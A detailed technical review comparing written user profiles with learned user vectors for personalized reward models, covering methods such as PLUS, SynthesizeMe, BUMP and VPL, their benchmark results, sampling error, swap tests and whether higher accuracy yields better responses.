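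With real people, the benefit of training the summarizer is uncertain. On new conversations from known PRISM users, trained profiles gave 62.9% accuracy and untrained ones 61.3%. With about 1,000 test comparisons, sampling error can move each figure by three points in either direction. On PRISM users who were not in the training data, the order reversed, to 59.7% for trained profiles and 62.3% for untrained ones. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of its participants. A summarizer that learns which details matter for 1,000 particular people may learn to ignore details that matter for others.

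### What the training costs

Training two models against each other's output is less stable than training either one alone. A profile that earned a high reward in one round may earn a lower one later because the reward model has changed. Nam and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with several agents learning at once, and they chose PPO partly because it works well in such cases. They still warn that the results may depend on settings such as the learning rates. In the repeated runs on P-2, the 95% interval around the mean was ±2.8 points with a trained summarizer and ±0.5 points with an untrained one.

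They suggest several remedies. Developers could train the reward model on the untrained summarizer's profiles first, so that its early feedback is meaningful. Developers could also freeze the summarizer after one pass through the data and keep training only the reward model, or train both for more than one pass. The last two options risk overfitting, in which the models memorize their training examples.

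PLUS also needs far more computation than adjusting a table of vectors. The summarizer must generate a new profile for each training example, one word at a time, while the program keeps the critic and the reward model in memory alongside it. The team used two to four H200s, data-centre processors with large memories, for models that are small by current standards. But developers train the shared system only once. After that, each new user requires only one short profile and no fitting.

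### Keeping the profile in plain language

Training the two models together creates another problem. The reward R(z) rises with the accuracy of the predictions, whether or not the words in the profile keep their usual meaning. If the summarizer began every profile of a user who values honesty with the word "overall", the reward model could learn to treat "overall" as a sign of that preference, and the profile would become a code that looks like English. PLUS discourages this with a penalty that grows as the summarizer moves away from the original language model, but Nam and colleagues found that a much weaker penalty worked better on Pets and PRISM.

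One way to check for a private code is to give the profiles to a model that took no part in the training. PLUS profiles raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting PRISM participants' choices from 52.2% to 73.0% on controversial topics and from 65.9% to 72.1% for new users. GPT-4o could not have learned a code, so the profiles must contain useful information in ordinary language.

It is less clear that the information was personal. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% for new users both with and without profiles, which is higher than GPT-4o scored with them. Many of the published PRISM profiles also contain similar advice, to give detailed and balanced answers that acknowledge several perspectives, so they may have helped GPT-4o mainly by describing what most participants liked. A swap test, in which GPT-4o is given another user's profile, would show how much of the gain depended on using the right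 person's.

Sorensen and colleagues avoid the problem by never training the model that writes the profiles. Their system is structured as an autoencoder, which compresses data into a short form and then tries to recover information from it. The encoder is an LLM that reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that might explain them. The decoder, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, reads this value profile and predicts the person's other ratings. Only the decoder is trained, using ordinary supervised learning on the ratings that the encoder did not see. Because the encoder is not trained, it cannot develop a code, so the decoder has to base its predictions on plain descriptions.

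The team gives two other reasons for freezing the encoder. Prompted LLMs already wrote profiles that kept most of the predictive information in the ratings, and an encoder fitted to one dataset might work less well on others. Freezing it also removes the moving target that makes PLUS hard to train, but accuracy then depends on how well the LLM writes profiles. Profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions on all four of the larger datasets, which cover opinion surveys, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Profiles by two smaller Gemma models did not help on the toxicity dataset.

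These results seem to conflict with the PLUS ablation, where even GPT-4o's untrained profiles added almost nothing on P-2. The amount of evidence may explain much of the difference. Participants gave an average of about 73 ratings in the opinion data and about 400 in the toxicity data. The encoder received a randomly sized share of these, usually far more than the two to four choices available in P-2. The topics also differ. People often describe their political opinions and their tolerance for offensive language, so an LLM has been trained on many such descriptions. A preference for the more honest of two competent answers is harder to spot.

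More data does not remove all ambiguity. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. A person who rejects three jokes about religion might be devout, or might dislike jokes about any group. The encoder's guess becomes a general statement about the person in the profile, and the decoder will apply it to questions where the two explanations lead to different answers. Sorensen and colleagues also expect profiles to work less well for people whose values are hard to put into ordinary language.

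### Guessing reasons and checking them

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, also leaves the LLM unchanged, but it checks the LLM's guesses against the user's choices before writing a profile. It produces a prompt for an LLM judge, which reads two responses and predicts which one the user would prefer instead of scoring each one.

In the first step, the LLM reads a comparison without knowing which response the user picked. It suggests what kind of person the user might be, explains which response such a person would prefer, and predicts the user's choice. The program keeps the explanation only if the prediction is correct. It repeats this ten times with random subsets of the user's choices, then tests each set of explanations on the user's other choices and keeps the set that predicts them best.

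In the second step, the LLM writes the persona from the surviving explanations and the choices they explain. In the third step, the program repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt. After another ten trials, it selects the past choices that are most useful as examples, along with their explanations. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The checks remove explanations that contradict the user's choices, but they cannot establish that the remaining ones are true. An LLM that guesses between two responses is right half the time, whatever reason it gives. The second check is also weak when data are scarce. If a user has ten comparisons available for building the prompt, about three are set aside for validation, and a set of explanations with no predictive value has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. If ten such sets were independent, there would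 be a 74% chance that at least one got a perfect score. A lucky set could then beat an informative one that made a single mistake.

Ryan and colleagues also improve the instruction that tells the LLM how to write a persona. An automatic optimizer tried 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, and favoured those whose personas led to better predictions for a separate group of users. This is a milder form of the feedback that PLUS uses, since the predictions change the wording of an instruction, not the LLM's weights. The team ran the optimizer only on PRISM, but the resulting instruction also worked on Chatbot Arena.

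Their tests with parts of the method removed make it possible to see how much the persona itself contributes. The figures below are for LLM judges built on two sizes of Llama, and the smaller one uses the instruction optimized for the larger one wherever a persona appears:

| Information about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
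| Persona | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

For the smaller model, the persona alone was better than no information. For the larger model, it was slightly worse than no information on both datasets, and adding the persona to the examples brought no improvement. The margins of error are about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one point on PRISM, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. But the larger model's gain clearly came from the examples. Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples convey nuances that a persona leaves out. The result counts against the claim that a written summary is the best use of a short history, although the examples include written explanations of the user's choices.

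SynthesizeMe requires no per-user training, but it requires many LLM calls. One trial takes up to ten predictions, seven for the choices to explain and three for validation. Ten trials in each of two steps add up to about 200 predictions per user, plus one call to write the persona. The team found that more trials improved accuracy further, but used ten to limit the running time.

### Training without comparisons

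PLUS needs comparisons to train its summarizer, and most chatbot users never provide any. BUMP (Bidirectional User Modeling via Profiles), which Ju and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains the profile writer on records of what people did. The idea is that someone should be able to recognize a person's later behaviour from a good profile, and the profile from the later behaviour.

The program shows the profile writer 15 items from a user's history, such as film tags or product reviews, and holds back the next one. A second LLM, which stays frozen, acts as the judge. It first reads the profile and ranks the held-back item among eight items from other users, according to how likely each is to belong to the person described. It then reads the held-back item and ranks the user's profile among eight profiles of other users. In both directions, the score is

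1 / log₂(rank + 1),

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.30 for last place out of nine. The judge ranks every list twice in different random orders, because LLMs tend to favour items in certain positions.

The two rankings correct different faults. A profile such as "enjoys well-made films" is consistent with almost anything the user might do next, but the judge could not pick it out from the profiles of other film lovers. A profile that dwells on one odd remark might be easy to identify but would predict little. The reward is the sum of the two scores, minus a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the writer could fill the profile with so many broad interests that any item would seem to fit. The penalty starts at a threshold T, set at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main experiments, and for a profile of n tokens above that threshold it equals

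exp(α(n − T)/T) − 1,

where α controls how steeply it rises. With α = 1, a profile of twice the permitted length would lose 1.72 points, while the two rankings together can earn at most 2.

The writer produces eight profiles for each user, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. The algorithm needs no critic, but training still took a machine with eight H100 processors, two of which only ran the judge. Because the judge's weights never change, the standard for a good profile is steadier than in PLUS, although a profile's score still depends on which other users are in the batch.

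Ju and colleagues tested the profiles on LaMP, a collection of personalization tasks. One task is to predict which of two papers a researcher would cite, and another is to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film. In each case they fine-tuned the same four-billion-parameter model to do the task, and varied only the text about the user:

| Text about the user | Citations | Film tags |
|---|---|---|
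| None | 53.2% | 56.5% |
| Profile by the untrained 4B writer | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| Profile by Gemini 3 Pro | 78.5% | 88.0% |
| Profile by a 4B writer trained on task labels | 79.3% | 88.9% |
| Profile by BUMP's 4B writer | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| The 15 items themselves | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The large improvement over the untrained writer supports Nam and colleagues' reply to the problem of irrelevant details, that feedback from predictions teaches an LLM what to put in a profile. The lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less meaningful because Gemini's instructions limited it to two or three sentences. When Ju and colleagues set BUMP's threshold at 100 tokens, its scores fell to 78.5% and 87.8%, about the same as Gemini's. On three tasks that involved writing in the user's style, the raw items worked better than any profile.

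The claim that BUMP needs no labels also requires some qualification. In the film task, each held-back item includes the tag the user chose, so the reward uses nearly the same information as a label would provide. The model that finally performs the task still learns from labelled examples.

These tests don't show how well BUMP would work for a reward model that compares chatbot responses. BUMP's reward favours whatever identifies a person, which in a chat log is often the subject matter. A profile might make a user's conversations easy to recognize by noting that she is a nurse who asks about shift patterns and Portuguese grammar, but not record whether she likes long answers. PLUS steers its summarizer away from topics for this reason. BUMP+, a stronger version of BUMP, makes topic a less reliable clue by choosing held-back items that differ from the rest of the user's history and by drawing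 some of the competing profiles from users with similar interests.

Developers who have some comparisons could combine the two kinds of feedback. When Ju and colleagues added a reward for correct task predictions to BUMP+, results improved on every measure, and accuracy on citations rose from 80.1% to 81.0%. For a personalized reward model, the equivalent would be to add the log-probability that PLUS already uses. The writer could then learn to describe people from plentiful conversation logs and use the scarcer comparisons to learn which parts of the description affect their choices.

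## Direct comparisons on the same data

Most results so far compare one kind of user representation with a shared model. Fewer experiments test text profiles and learned vectors on the same users and choices. Their rankings conflict, and in several experiments a reward model with no information about the user beats both.

### A trained summarizer against a trained encoder

The experiments by Nam and colleagues come closest to a clean test of text against vectors. PLUS's summarizer and VPL's encoder read the same number of past choices, and both learn from how well the reward model predicts another choice by the same user. The summarizer outputs a few dozen words, while the encoder outputs 512 numbers. A third reward model reads the past choices as raw examples. In the table, scores with a margin are means over three training runs with 95% intervals, and the others come from single runs.

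| Method | Pets, Qwen 0.5B | P-2, Qwen 0.5B | P-2, Qwen 3B | P-2, Llama 3B | P-4, Qwen 0.5B | P-4, Qwen 3B | P-4, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 44.2 ± 7.0% | 58.1 ± 0.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% | 53.5 ± 3.3% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| VPL | 100 ± 0% | 58.4 ± 0.9% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 54.2 ± 5.8% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Raw examples | 100 ± 0% | 59.6 ± 1.8% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 57.2 ± 1.0% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
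| PLUS | 99.8 ± 0.9% | 69.4 ± 2.8% | 69.9% | 66.9% | 62.1 ± 0.7% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Pets is too easy to show a difference between text profiles and learned vectors, because every method that sees the user's past choices gets nearly everything right. On P-2, PLUS leads VPL by 11 points with the smallest reward model. The test set has 2,000 comparisons, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. VPL scores almost the same as the shared model, so its vectors added almost nothing. On P-4, PLUS leads by about eight points with the smallest reward model and by four or five with the larger ones.

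PLUS also used a second model, with three billion parameters, to write the profiles, but size alone does not explain its lead. Using three-billion-parameter reward models left VPL's score about the same on P-2 and raised it to only about 58% on P-4. An untrained summarizer as large as PLUS's added little on P-2. Reward models with seven and eight billion parameters that read raw examples reached about 62% on P-2 and 59% on P-4, still below PLUS.

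VPL's encoder may not have learned to infer which of P-2's two types a user belongs to from two to four choices. This is more likely than what Nam and colleagues suspect, that VPL's fixed-length vector discards too much information, because recording one of two types takes very little space.

The encoder did learn this in the original experiments by Poddar and colleagues. VPL scored 74.75% on their version of P-2, 25 points above the shared model, but in the newer experiment it beat the shared model by only a quarter of a point. On P-4, its gain shrank from eight points to less than one. The datasets differ, and the newer P-2 appears to be harder. Even when Nam and colleagues gave the small reward model each user's true priority, it scored only 69.1%, so a perfect encoder would probably have fallen short of VPL's original score.

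Differences in training may also have contributed to the result. Poddar and colleagues had to repeat each training comparison with different past choices. Nam and colleagues don't describe doing this, though they used the original VPL code and tried two learning rates and three batch sizes. Their result is good evidence that PLUS works on this data, but weaker evidence that a learned user vector could not work on it.

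On PRISM, where the choices come from real people, the gap is much smaller. For known users, PLUS scored 62.9%, VPL 60.4%, raw examples 60.1% and the shared model 59.8%. With roughly 1,000 test comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors of PLUS and VPL were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and PLUS's 2.5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

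Both models judged the same comparisons, which can make the estimate of the difference more precise. But the lead is significant at the usual 95% level only if exactly one of the two models was right in less than about 16% of the test set. Two other results from the same test are also reasons not to read much into the lead. Distributional preference learning, which predicts an average and a spread for each response's score but treats all users alike, reached 61.8%, more than VPL. A reward model given the participants' own survey ratings, a simple form of stated profile, reached 62.6%.

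### Personas and vectors on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe with VPL, PAL and Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a network to predict a user's choices from embeddings of that user's earlier choices. They also fine-tuned ordinary reward models shared across users. All methods used Llama models, and the margins are 95% intervals. They could not run VPL and PAL at the largest model size because of hardware limits.

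| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 ± 4.1% | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 62.0 ± 4.0% | 52.1 ± 1.3% | 55.2 ± 1.3% | 57.0 ± 1.3% |
| GPO | 53.9 ± 4.1% | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 58.1 ± 4.1% | 55.3 ± 1.3% | 56.5 ± 1.2% | 55.7 ± 1.2% |
| VPL | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.9 ± 5.7% | – | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 58.2 ± 1.8% | – |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 5.6% | 56.7 ± 5.8% | – | 56.8 ± 1.8% | 54.2 ± 1.7% | – |
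| Shared reward model | 69.0 ± 5.3% | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 71.5 ± 5.1% | 61.7 ± 1.7% | 64.3 ± 1.7% | 63.5 ± 1.7% |
| Shared model plus personas | 69.0 ± 5.5% | 67.3 ± 5.5% | 72.2 ± 5.3% | 61.5 ± 1.8% | 63.1 ± 1.7% | 64.0 ± 1.7% |

The paper's claim that SynthesizeMe beats other personalized reward models by up to 4.93 points comes from Chatbot Arena with the eight-billion-parameter model. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With the smallest model, PAL beats SynthesizeMe by almost six points on the same data. PRISM has far more test comparisons, and there VPL beats SynthesizeMe by six points at the smallest size and three at the middle size. Both gaps are larger than sampling error would explain, so the clearest differences between text and vectors in this table favour vectors.

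However, the vector methods had the advantage of learning from the choices of 280 other PRISM users, while the SynthesizeMe judge is a general-purpose LLM with no training on PRISM choices. VPL could therefore have gained by learning preferences that PRISM participants tend to share. On Chatbot Arena, which had only 23 users to learn from, VPL had no clear lead. Ryan and colleagues' filtering of the benchmark may also have hurt the prompted judges in particular, because it removed the comparisons on which five LLM judges agreed, and many of those would have been easy for another LLM judge.

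The shared reward model is strong evidence that learning common tastes matters. It has no user representation, yet it beats every method designed to personalize, often by a wide margin. It also trained on much more data, about 43,500 PRISM comparisons and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena, without the benchmark's filtering. These included the test users' earlier choices, but not the choices it had to predict. A fair test of personalization would add each kind of user representation to this strong model. The team did this only with text. Adding personas changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margins of error. Adding both personas and examples changed it by between −2.5 and +1.4 points.

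Those small changes do not prove that text is useless to a trained reward model, because many of the training examples had no persona. SynthesizeMe could not build one for users with too few choices, which left about 40% of the PRISM training comparisons and over 80% of those from Chatbot Arena without one.

The scores in the SynthesizeMe row are also for a persona combined with selected past choices, and in the ablation with the largest model, the gain came from the choices. On PRISM, the persona alone scored 55.0% with the eight-billion-parameter model, while VPL scored 58.2%. An argument for written summaries therefore can't be based on SynthesizeMe's overall scores.

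Two other written inputs did no better. With the eight-billion-parameter model, an LLM judge given a running list of facts about the user, modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature, scored 58.1% on Chatbot Arena and 54.2% on PRISM. Demographic details gave 54.1% on PRISM.

### A benchmark with one question per user

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, *Personalized RewardBench*, from 2,830 questions in three domains. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of points that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addresses these points and another that avoids them, and a reward model should score the first higher. The table gives the main results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the appendix results for a three-billion-parameter version.

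| Method | Arts, 8B | Lifestyle, 8B | Society, 8B | Arts, 3B | Lifestyle, 3B | Society, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 61.6% |

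With the larger model, VPL beats SynthesizeMe by nine points on lifestyle questions and almost five on society, while SynthesizeMe is slightly ahead on arts. PAL performs at chance. With the smaller model, SynthesizeMe leads VPL by more than 13 points in every domain. Sampling error on these test sets is about three points either way, so it can't account for the reversal on lifestyle and society.

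These scores are very weak evidence for comparing text with vectors, because the benchmark cannot run the methods as their designers intended. A user who appears only once has no past comparisons for VPL to encode, PAL to fit weights to, or SynthesizeMe to explain and check. The team therefore trained all the methods on Chatbot Arena data and changed how each one obtains its user representation. These three now start from text and convert it into numbers. VPL encodes a written profile as part of the prompt, and PAL uses a small network to predict the user's weights from their recent posts. SynthesizeMe became a Bradley-Terry model that receives an embedding of a persona written from the user's earlier questions.

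The appendix repeats the table's results under the heading "without profile". When Ma and colleagues gave the larger model a profile, VPL improved to 62.7% on arts and 70.5% on lifestyle and stayed about level on society, at 66.7%. SynthesizeMe barely changed on arts and lifestyle and fell by a point on society. Profiles helped the larger model in 12 of 15 cases, but with the smaller model, adding them made both the Bradley-Terry model and SynthesizeMe worse in every domain.

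Reward models can also do well on this benchmark without knowing the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% with no user information, higher than any personalized model. The team attributes this to an overlap between what individual users ask for and what makes an answer good in general. Human annotators also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier trained on the same domain picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time using only the frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of". SynthesizeMe with the larger model scored no better than this classifier. But when Gemini was given the user's actual list of points, it was right at least 97% of the time, so better personalization could still raise scores considerably.

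### A swap test with vectors and personas

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for choosing the best of 64 responses. It uses XRec, a collection in which an LLM explains why a product or place suits a particular Amazon, Yelp or Google user. The LLM reads a short profile of the user and writes 64 candidate explanations, and each method picks one. ROUGE-L scores the chosen text from 0 to 1 by how closely it follows the wording and word order of an explanation by that user.

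The team built past comparisons for each user from up to eight of their earlier interactions, treating the candidate closer to the user's own text as preferred. VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe used the same frozen embeddings and had about 2.8 million trainable parameters each, which makes this the most evenly matched test of the vector methods. GPO used its official design. SynthesizeMe generated a persona and used an eight-billion-parameter LLM to choose between candidates in a knockout tournament. The last row is the team's own small ranking model, which takes an embedding of the user's profile as input and uses no comparisons from the test users.

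| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| The team's ranking model | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

Learned vectors clearly beat SynthesizeMe, which did hardly better than picking at random and about as well as the same LLM judge without any persona. The team then ran a swap test, giving each user another user's fitted weights, embedding or past choices. This changed the score by at most 0.0008 for all the trained methods, including the team's own. VPL's lead over SynthesizeMe on Amazon is 0.067, more than 80 times as large, so nearly all of the vector methods' advantage must come from something other than information about the individual user.

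The trained methods probably did better because they had learned from examples which candidates tend to resemble what users write, whereas the SynthesizeMe judge had to guess. Ma and colleagues explain the swap result by noting that the LLM already had the user's profile when it wrote the candidates. All 64 were therefore personalized to some extent, and the remaining differences between them had little to do with the individual. Eight comparisons based on overlapping words may also contain little information about a person's taste. In either case, the test doesn't show whether vectors represent users better than text. It does show that a method with a user representation can win a comparison without making real use of it, and the other head-to-head comparisons in this section report no swap test that would rule this out.

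### Stored IDs against demographic descriptions

None of these comparisons between text and vectors includes an ID vector. Nam and colleagues' known-user test on PRISM would suit one well because it covers about 1,000 people with several earlier conversations each, but none of their six baselines is an ID vector.

The nearest evidence comes from research on annotators, the people who label texts for training data. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned LLMs to predict how individual annotators would rate a text. They compared models given an identifier for each annotator with models given each annotator's sociodemographic attributes. Identifiers usually gave better predictions for annotators seen in training, though even the best models were far from perfect.

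Attributes seemed to help with known annotators, but the models had not learned patterns that carried over to new ones. This can happen when an unusual combination of attributes works as an identifier. If only one annotator in the data is a retired man with a doctorate, the model can learn his habits without learning anything about retired men or people with doctorates. Neither attributes nor identifiers are then much use for an annotator who was not in the training data. The team also cites research with the opposite result, in which sociodemographic information predicted individual ratings better than identifiers did.

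*Beyond Demographics* studies ratings of texts, not reward models, which have to predict a choice between two responses. Demographic attributes are also a poor substitute for a text profile because they don't include the person's preferences. For known people, the study supports using stored IDs over demographic descriptions. This fits the finding by Ryan and colleagues that past choices were more useful than demographics on PRISM. The study doesn't show whether an ID vector would beat a good written summary of someone's choices.

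### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the underlying language models and how well each team trained them. On Personalized RewardBench, replacing the eight-billion-parameter Llama with the smaller one lowered VPL's score by 4 to 13 points and raised the Bradley-Terry model's by about 10 to 14. This looks more like training that worked well with one model and badly with another than an effect of using text or vectors. With prompted judges, too, the choice of LLM can matter more than the user representation. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% with no user information, well above the Llama judges with SynthesizeMe. Adding SynthesizeMe lowered Gemini's score to 66.4%. They suspect that Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data.

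A team also knows its own method better than its rivals' methods, and reproductions often fall short of the original claims. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that LoRe's released code did not reproduce the method's published gains over a shared model. Their own version of one LoRe baseline scored 55.59%, compared with 55.55% for the released code, so a mistake on their side is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

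Even results on the same dataset may not be comparable, because each team converts PRISM's ratings into comparisons by its own rules. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, a shared reward model scored 59.8% and VPL beat it by 0.6 points. In the one by Ryan and colleagues, the shared model scored 62% to 64% and VPL trailed it by three to six points. In the one by Rezk and colleagues, the shared model scored 77.9% and VPL trailed it by 9.5 points. Rezk and colleagues evaluated six personalization methods, and no personalized reward model matched the shared one on PRISM. PReF came closest, at 74.3%.

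PLUS's lead over VPL on the simulated P-2 and P-4 users is the most convincing result for text, because the gap is large and both methods learned from the same kind of evidence. With real people, the clearest result for vectors is VPL's lead over SynthesizeMe on PRISM, but only VPL had trained on other participants' choices. No experiment has yet trained a summarizer, an encoder and a set of ID vectors on the same large collection of real choices, with equal tuning and a swap test for each.

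### Whether higher accuracy leads to better responses

Developers want a reward model mainly for the responses it helps produce, and pairwise accuracy is only a convenient proxy for their quality. Rezk and colleagues tested the connection between accuracy and response quality using reward-guided decoding, which leaves the LLM unchanged and applies the reward model during generation. At each step, the program adds the LLM's log-probability for each likely next word to a weighted reward for the text so far, then picks the word with the highest total. This avoids training a separate LLM for every user, but the reward model has to judge unfinished text, which it was not trained to do.

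The team first measured how often this combined score still ranked the user's preferred response above the rejected one, which they call policy accuracy. They used Kendall's τ to check whether methods with higher pairwise accuracy also had higher policy accuracy. τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On Reddit TL;DR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the LLM. At 0.31, about 65% of pairs of methods were in the same order in both rankings. A simple design with a separate small network for each user had 77% pairwise accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, lower than the LLM achieved without any reward model. On PRISM, VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite its 9.5-point deficit in pairwise accuracy.

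To measure the responses themselves, the team built Pref-LaMP, in which the task is to write a title for a researcher's abstract. The preferred response is the title the researcher chose, and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar abstract. The team compared generated titles with the researchers' own using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. With a seven-billion-parameter LLM, the best reward-based methods all scored 45.9 to 46.0 out of 100, although their pairwise accuracies differed by 20 points. Across all methods and LLM sizes, τ between pairwise accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11.

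With about ten methods in each ranking, chance alone typically moves τ by about 0.25 in either direction, so these slightly negative values do not mean that accuracy makes responses worse. The study also included no reward model that reads text profiles, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether someone would like a title. The 20-point differences that had no effect on the output are stronger evidence. They suggest that the much smaller gaps between text and vectors on PRISM may not matter to users, at least when the system uses the reward model word by word.

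Ma and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with two other uses of a reward model, picking the best of 16 finished responses and training the LLM by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge checked the resulting responses against the list of points each user wanted. The team ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of these responses, and compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which also runs from −1 to 1. For Personalized RewardBench, ρ was 0.26 when choosing among 16 responses and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

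The team presents this as evidence that accuracy on its benchmark predicts real performance. But with only six models, ρ would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The most accurate model produced the best responses in both settings, but the least accurate, which averaged about 54%, produced the second-best. All six were general reward models with no user representation, so the study doesn't test whether a more accurate personalized model leads to more personal responses.

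Using a reward model to evaluate the responses does not solve the problem. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model on Pref-LaMP to score the titles it had helped to write. The shared model scored these titles above the LLM's ordinary ones 99.9% of the time, even though they were no closer to the researchers' own titles than those from much less accurate reward models. Nam and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring responses with a separate reward model. GPT-4o's responses written with a PLUS profile scored higher than its default responses in 72% of cases. But the separate model relied on PRISM participants' survey ratings and correctly predicted new users' actual choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than a shared model did.

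In the study by Rezk and colleagues, the best titles came from a method that used no reward model. It retrieved a few of the researcher's earlier abstracts and titles and placed them in the LLM's prompt. With the seven-billion-parameter LLM, this method scored 48.9, about three points more than the best reward-based method. Reward models still improved on the smallest LLMs' unaided titles, but larger LLMs made better use of the examples in the prompt.

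## Users the model has never seen

In almost all of these comparisons, each method had at least a few of the user's past choices to work with, but a new user has made none. A stated profile then seems to have a clear advantage, because the system can use it immediately, while a system built on learned vectors has to start with a generic vector. The size of this advantage depends on how well the generic vector works and how much a stated profile improves the predictions.

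### What the system uses before the first choice

A design with ID vectors can train its substitute in advance. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM with personalized DPO, which evaluates each comparison twice, once with the vector of the person who made it and once with a generic vector. Training minimizes

α · loss(own vector) + (1 − α) · loss(generic vector),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone's comparisons shape the generic vector, so it comes to represent the tastes that users share, and a new user gets roughly what an ordinary shared model would provide. This fits the earlier results on Reddit summaries, where personalized DPO and ordinary DPO were almost equally accurate for new users.

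With a reward basis, the system can start a new user with the average of the known users' weights. Because the score is a weighted sum, these weights give each response the average of the known users' scores. In the earlier example, Ana's score gap was 0.7 and Ben's was −0.9, so their average weights, (0.2, 0.6), give a gap of −0.1. The model then predicts a 47.5% chance that the new user prefers the detailed response, which is sensible when the known users are split.

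For a user with no history, an encoder such as VPL's has nothing to encode, so the natural default is the centre of its prior distribution. But VPL's encoder always receives some comparisons during training, and no step specifically trains the scoring network to predict average tastes at that point. Developers could add such a step by sometimes giving the encoder an empty history.

PRISM-X suggests that using a good generic model in place of individual user vectors loses little. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a model trained on everyone's pooled choices 4.3 points above an untuned Llama model. They rated the model with individual vectors 5.8 points above the untuned model, so the vectors added only about 1.5 points. The pooled model's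 training data included the participants' own past choices, so these ratings don't quite reflect what a new user would experience, but the pooled model is clearly a strong baseline for text profiles to improve on.

The fourth model received text about the participant in its system prompt. For some participants, this text contained only demographic details. For others, it also included a GPT-4o summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. Participants chose this model's first response in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the untuned model. Much of this gap arose because the prompted model wrote shorter responses. After the team adjusted for length, the model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The prompts were also unoptimized and the models fairly small, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models.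 The experiment tested LLMs that write responses, not reward models that score them, but it shows that giving a model accurate information about a person can make its responses less popular with that person.

### Two tests of PLUS with opposite results

Nam and colleagues tested reward models on new users in two ways. The first test used the stricter version of Pets, which replaces dogs and cats with birds and rabbits after training. In the second, they trained on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested on 308 others. The methods that read past choices were given three choices from each user, so only the last row of the table is a true cold start. The margins for Pets are 95% intervals over three training runs, and the PRISM figures have no margins.

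| Method | Pets, new animals | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.5 ± 6.5% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning (also shared) | 49.0 ± 1.2% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 44.8 ± 10.0% | 59.1% |
| Raw examples | 72.5 ± 7.8% | 60.6% |
| Untrained summarizer | 85.8 ± 10.0% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 93.7 ± 10.0% | 59.7% |
| User's preferences stated in the input | 100 ± 0% | 62.3% |

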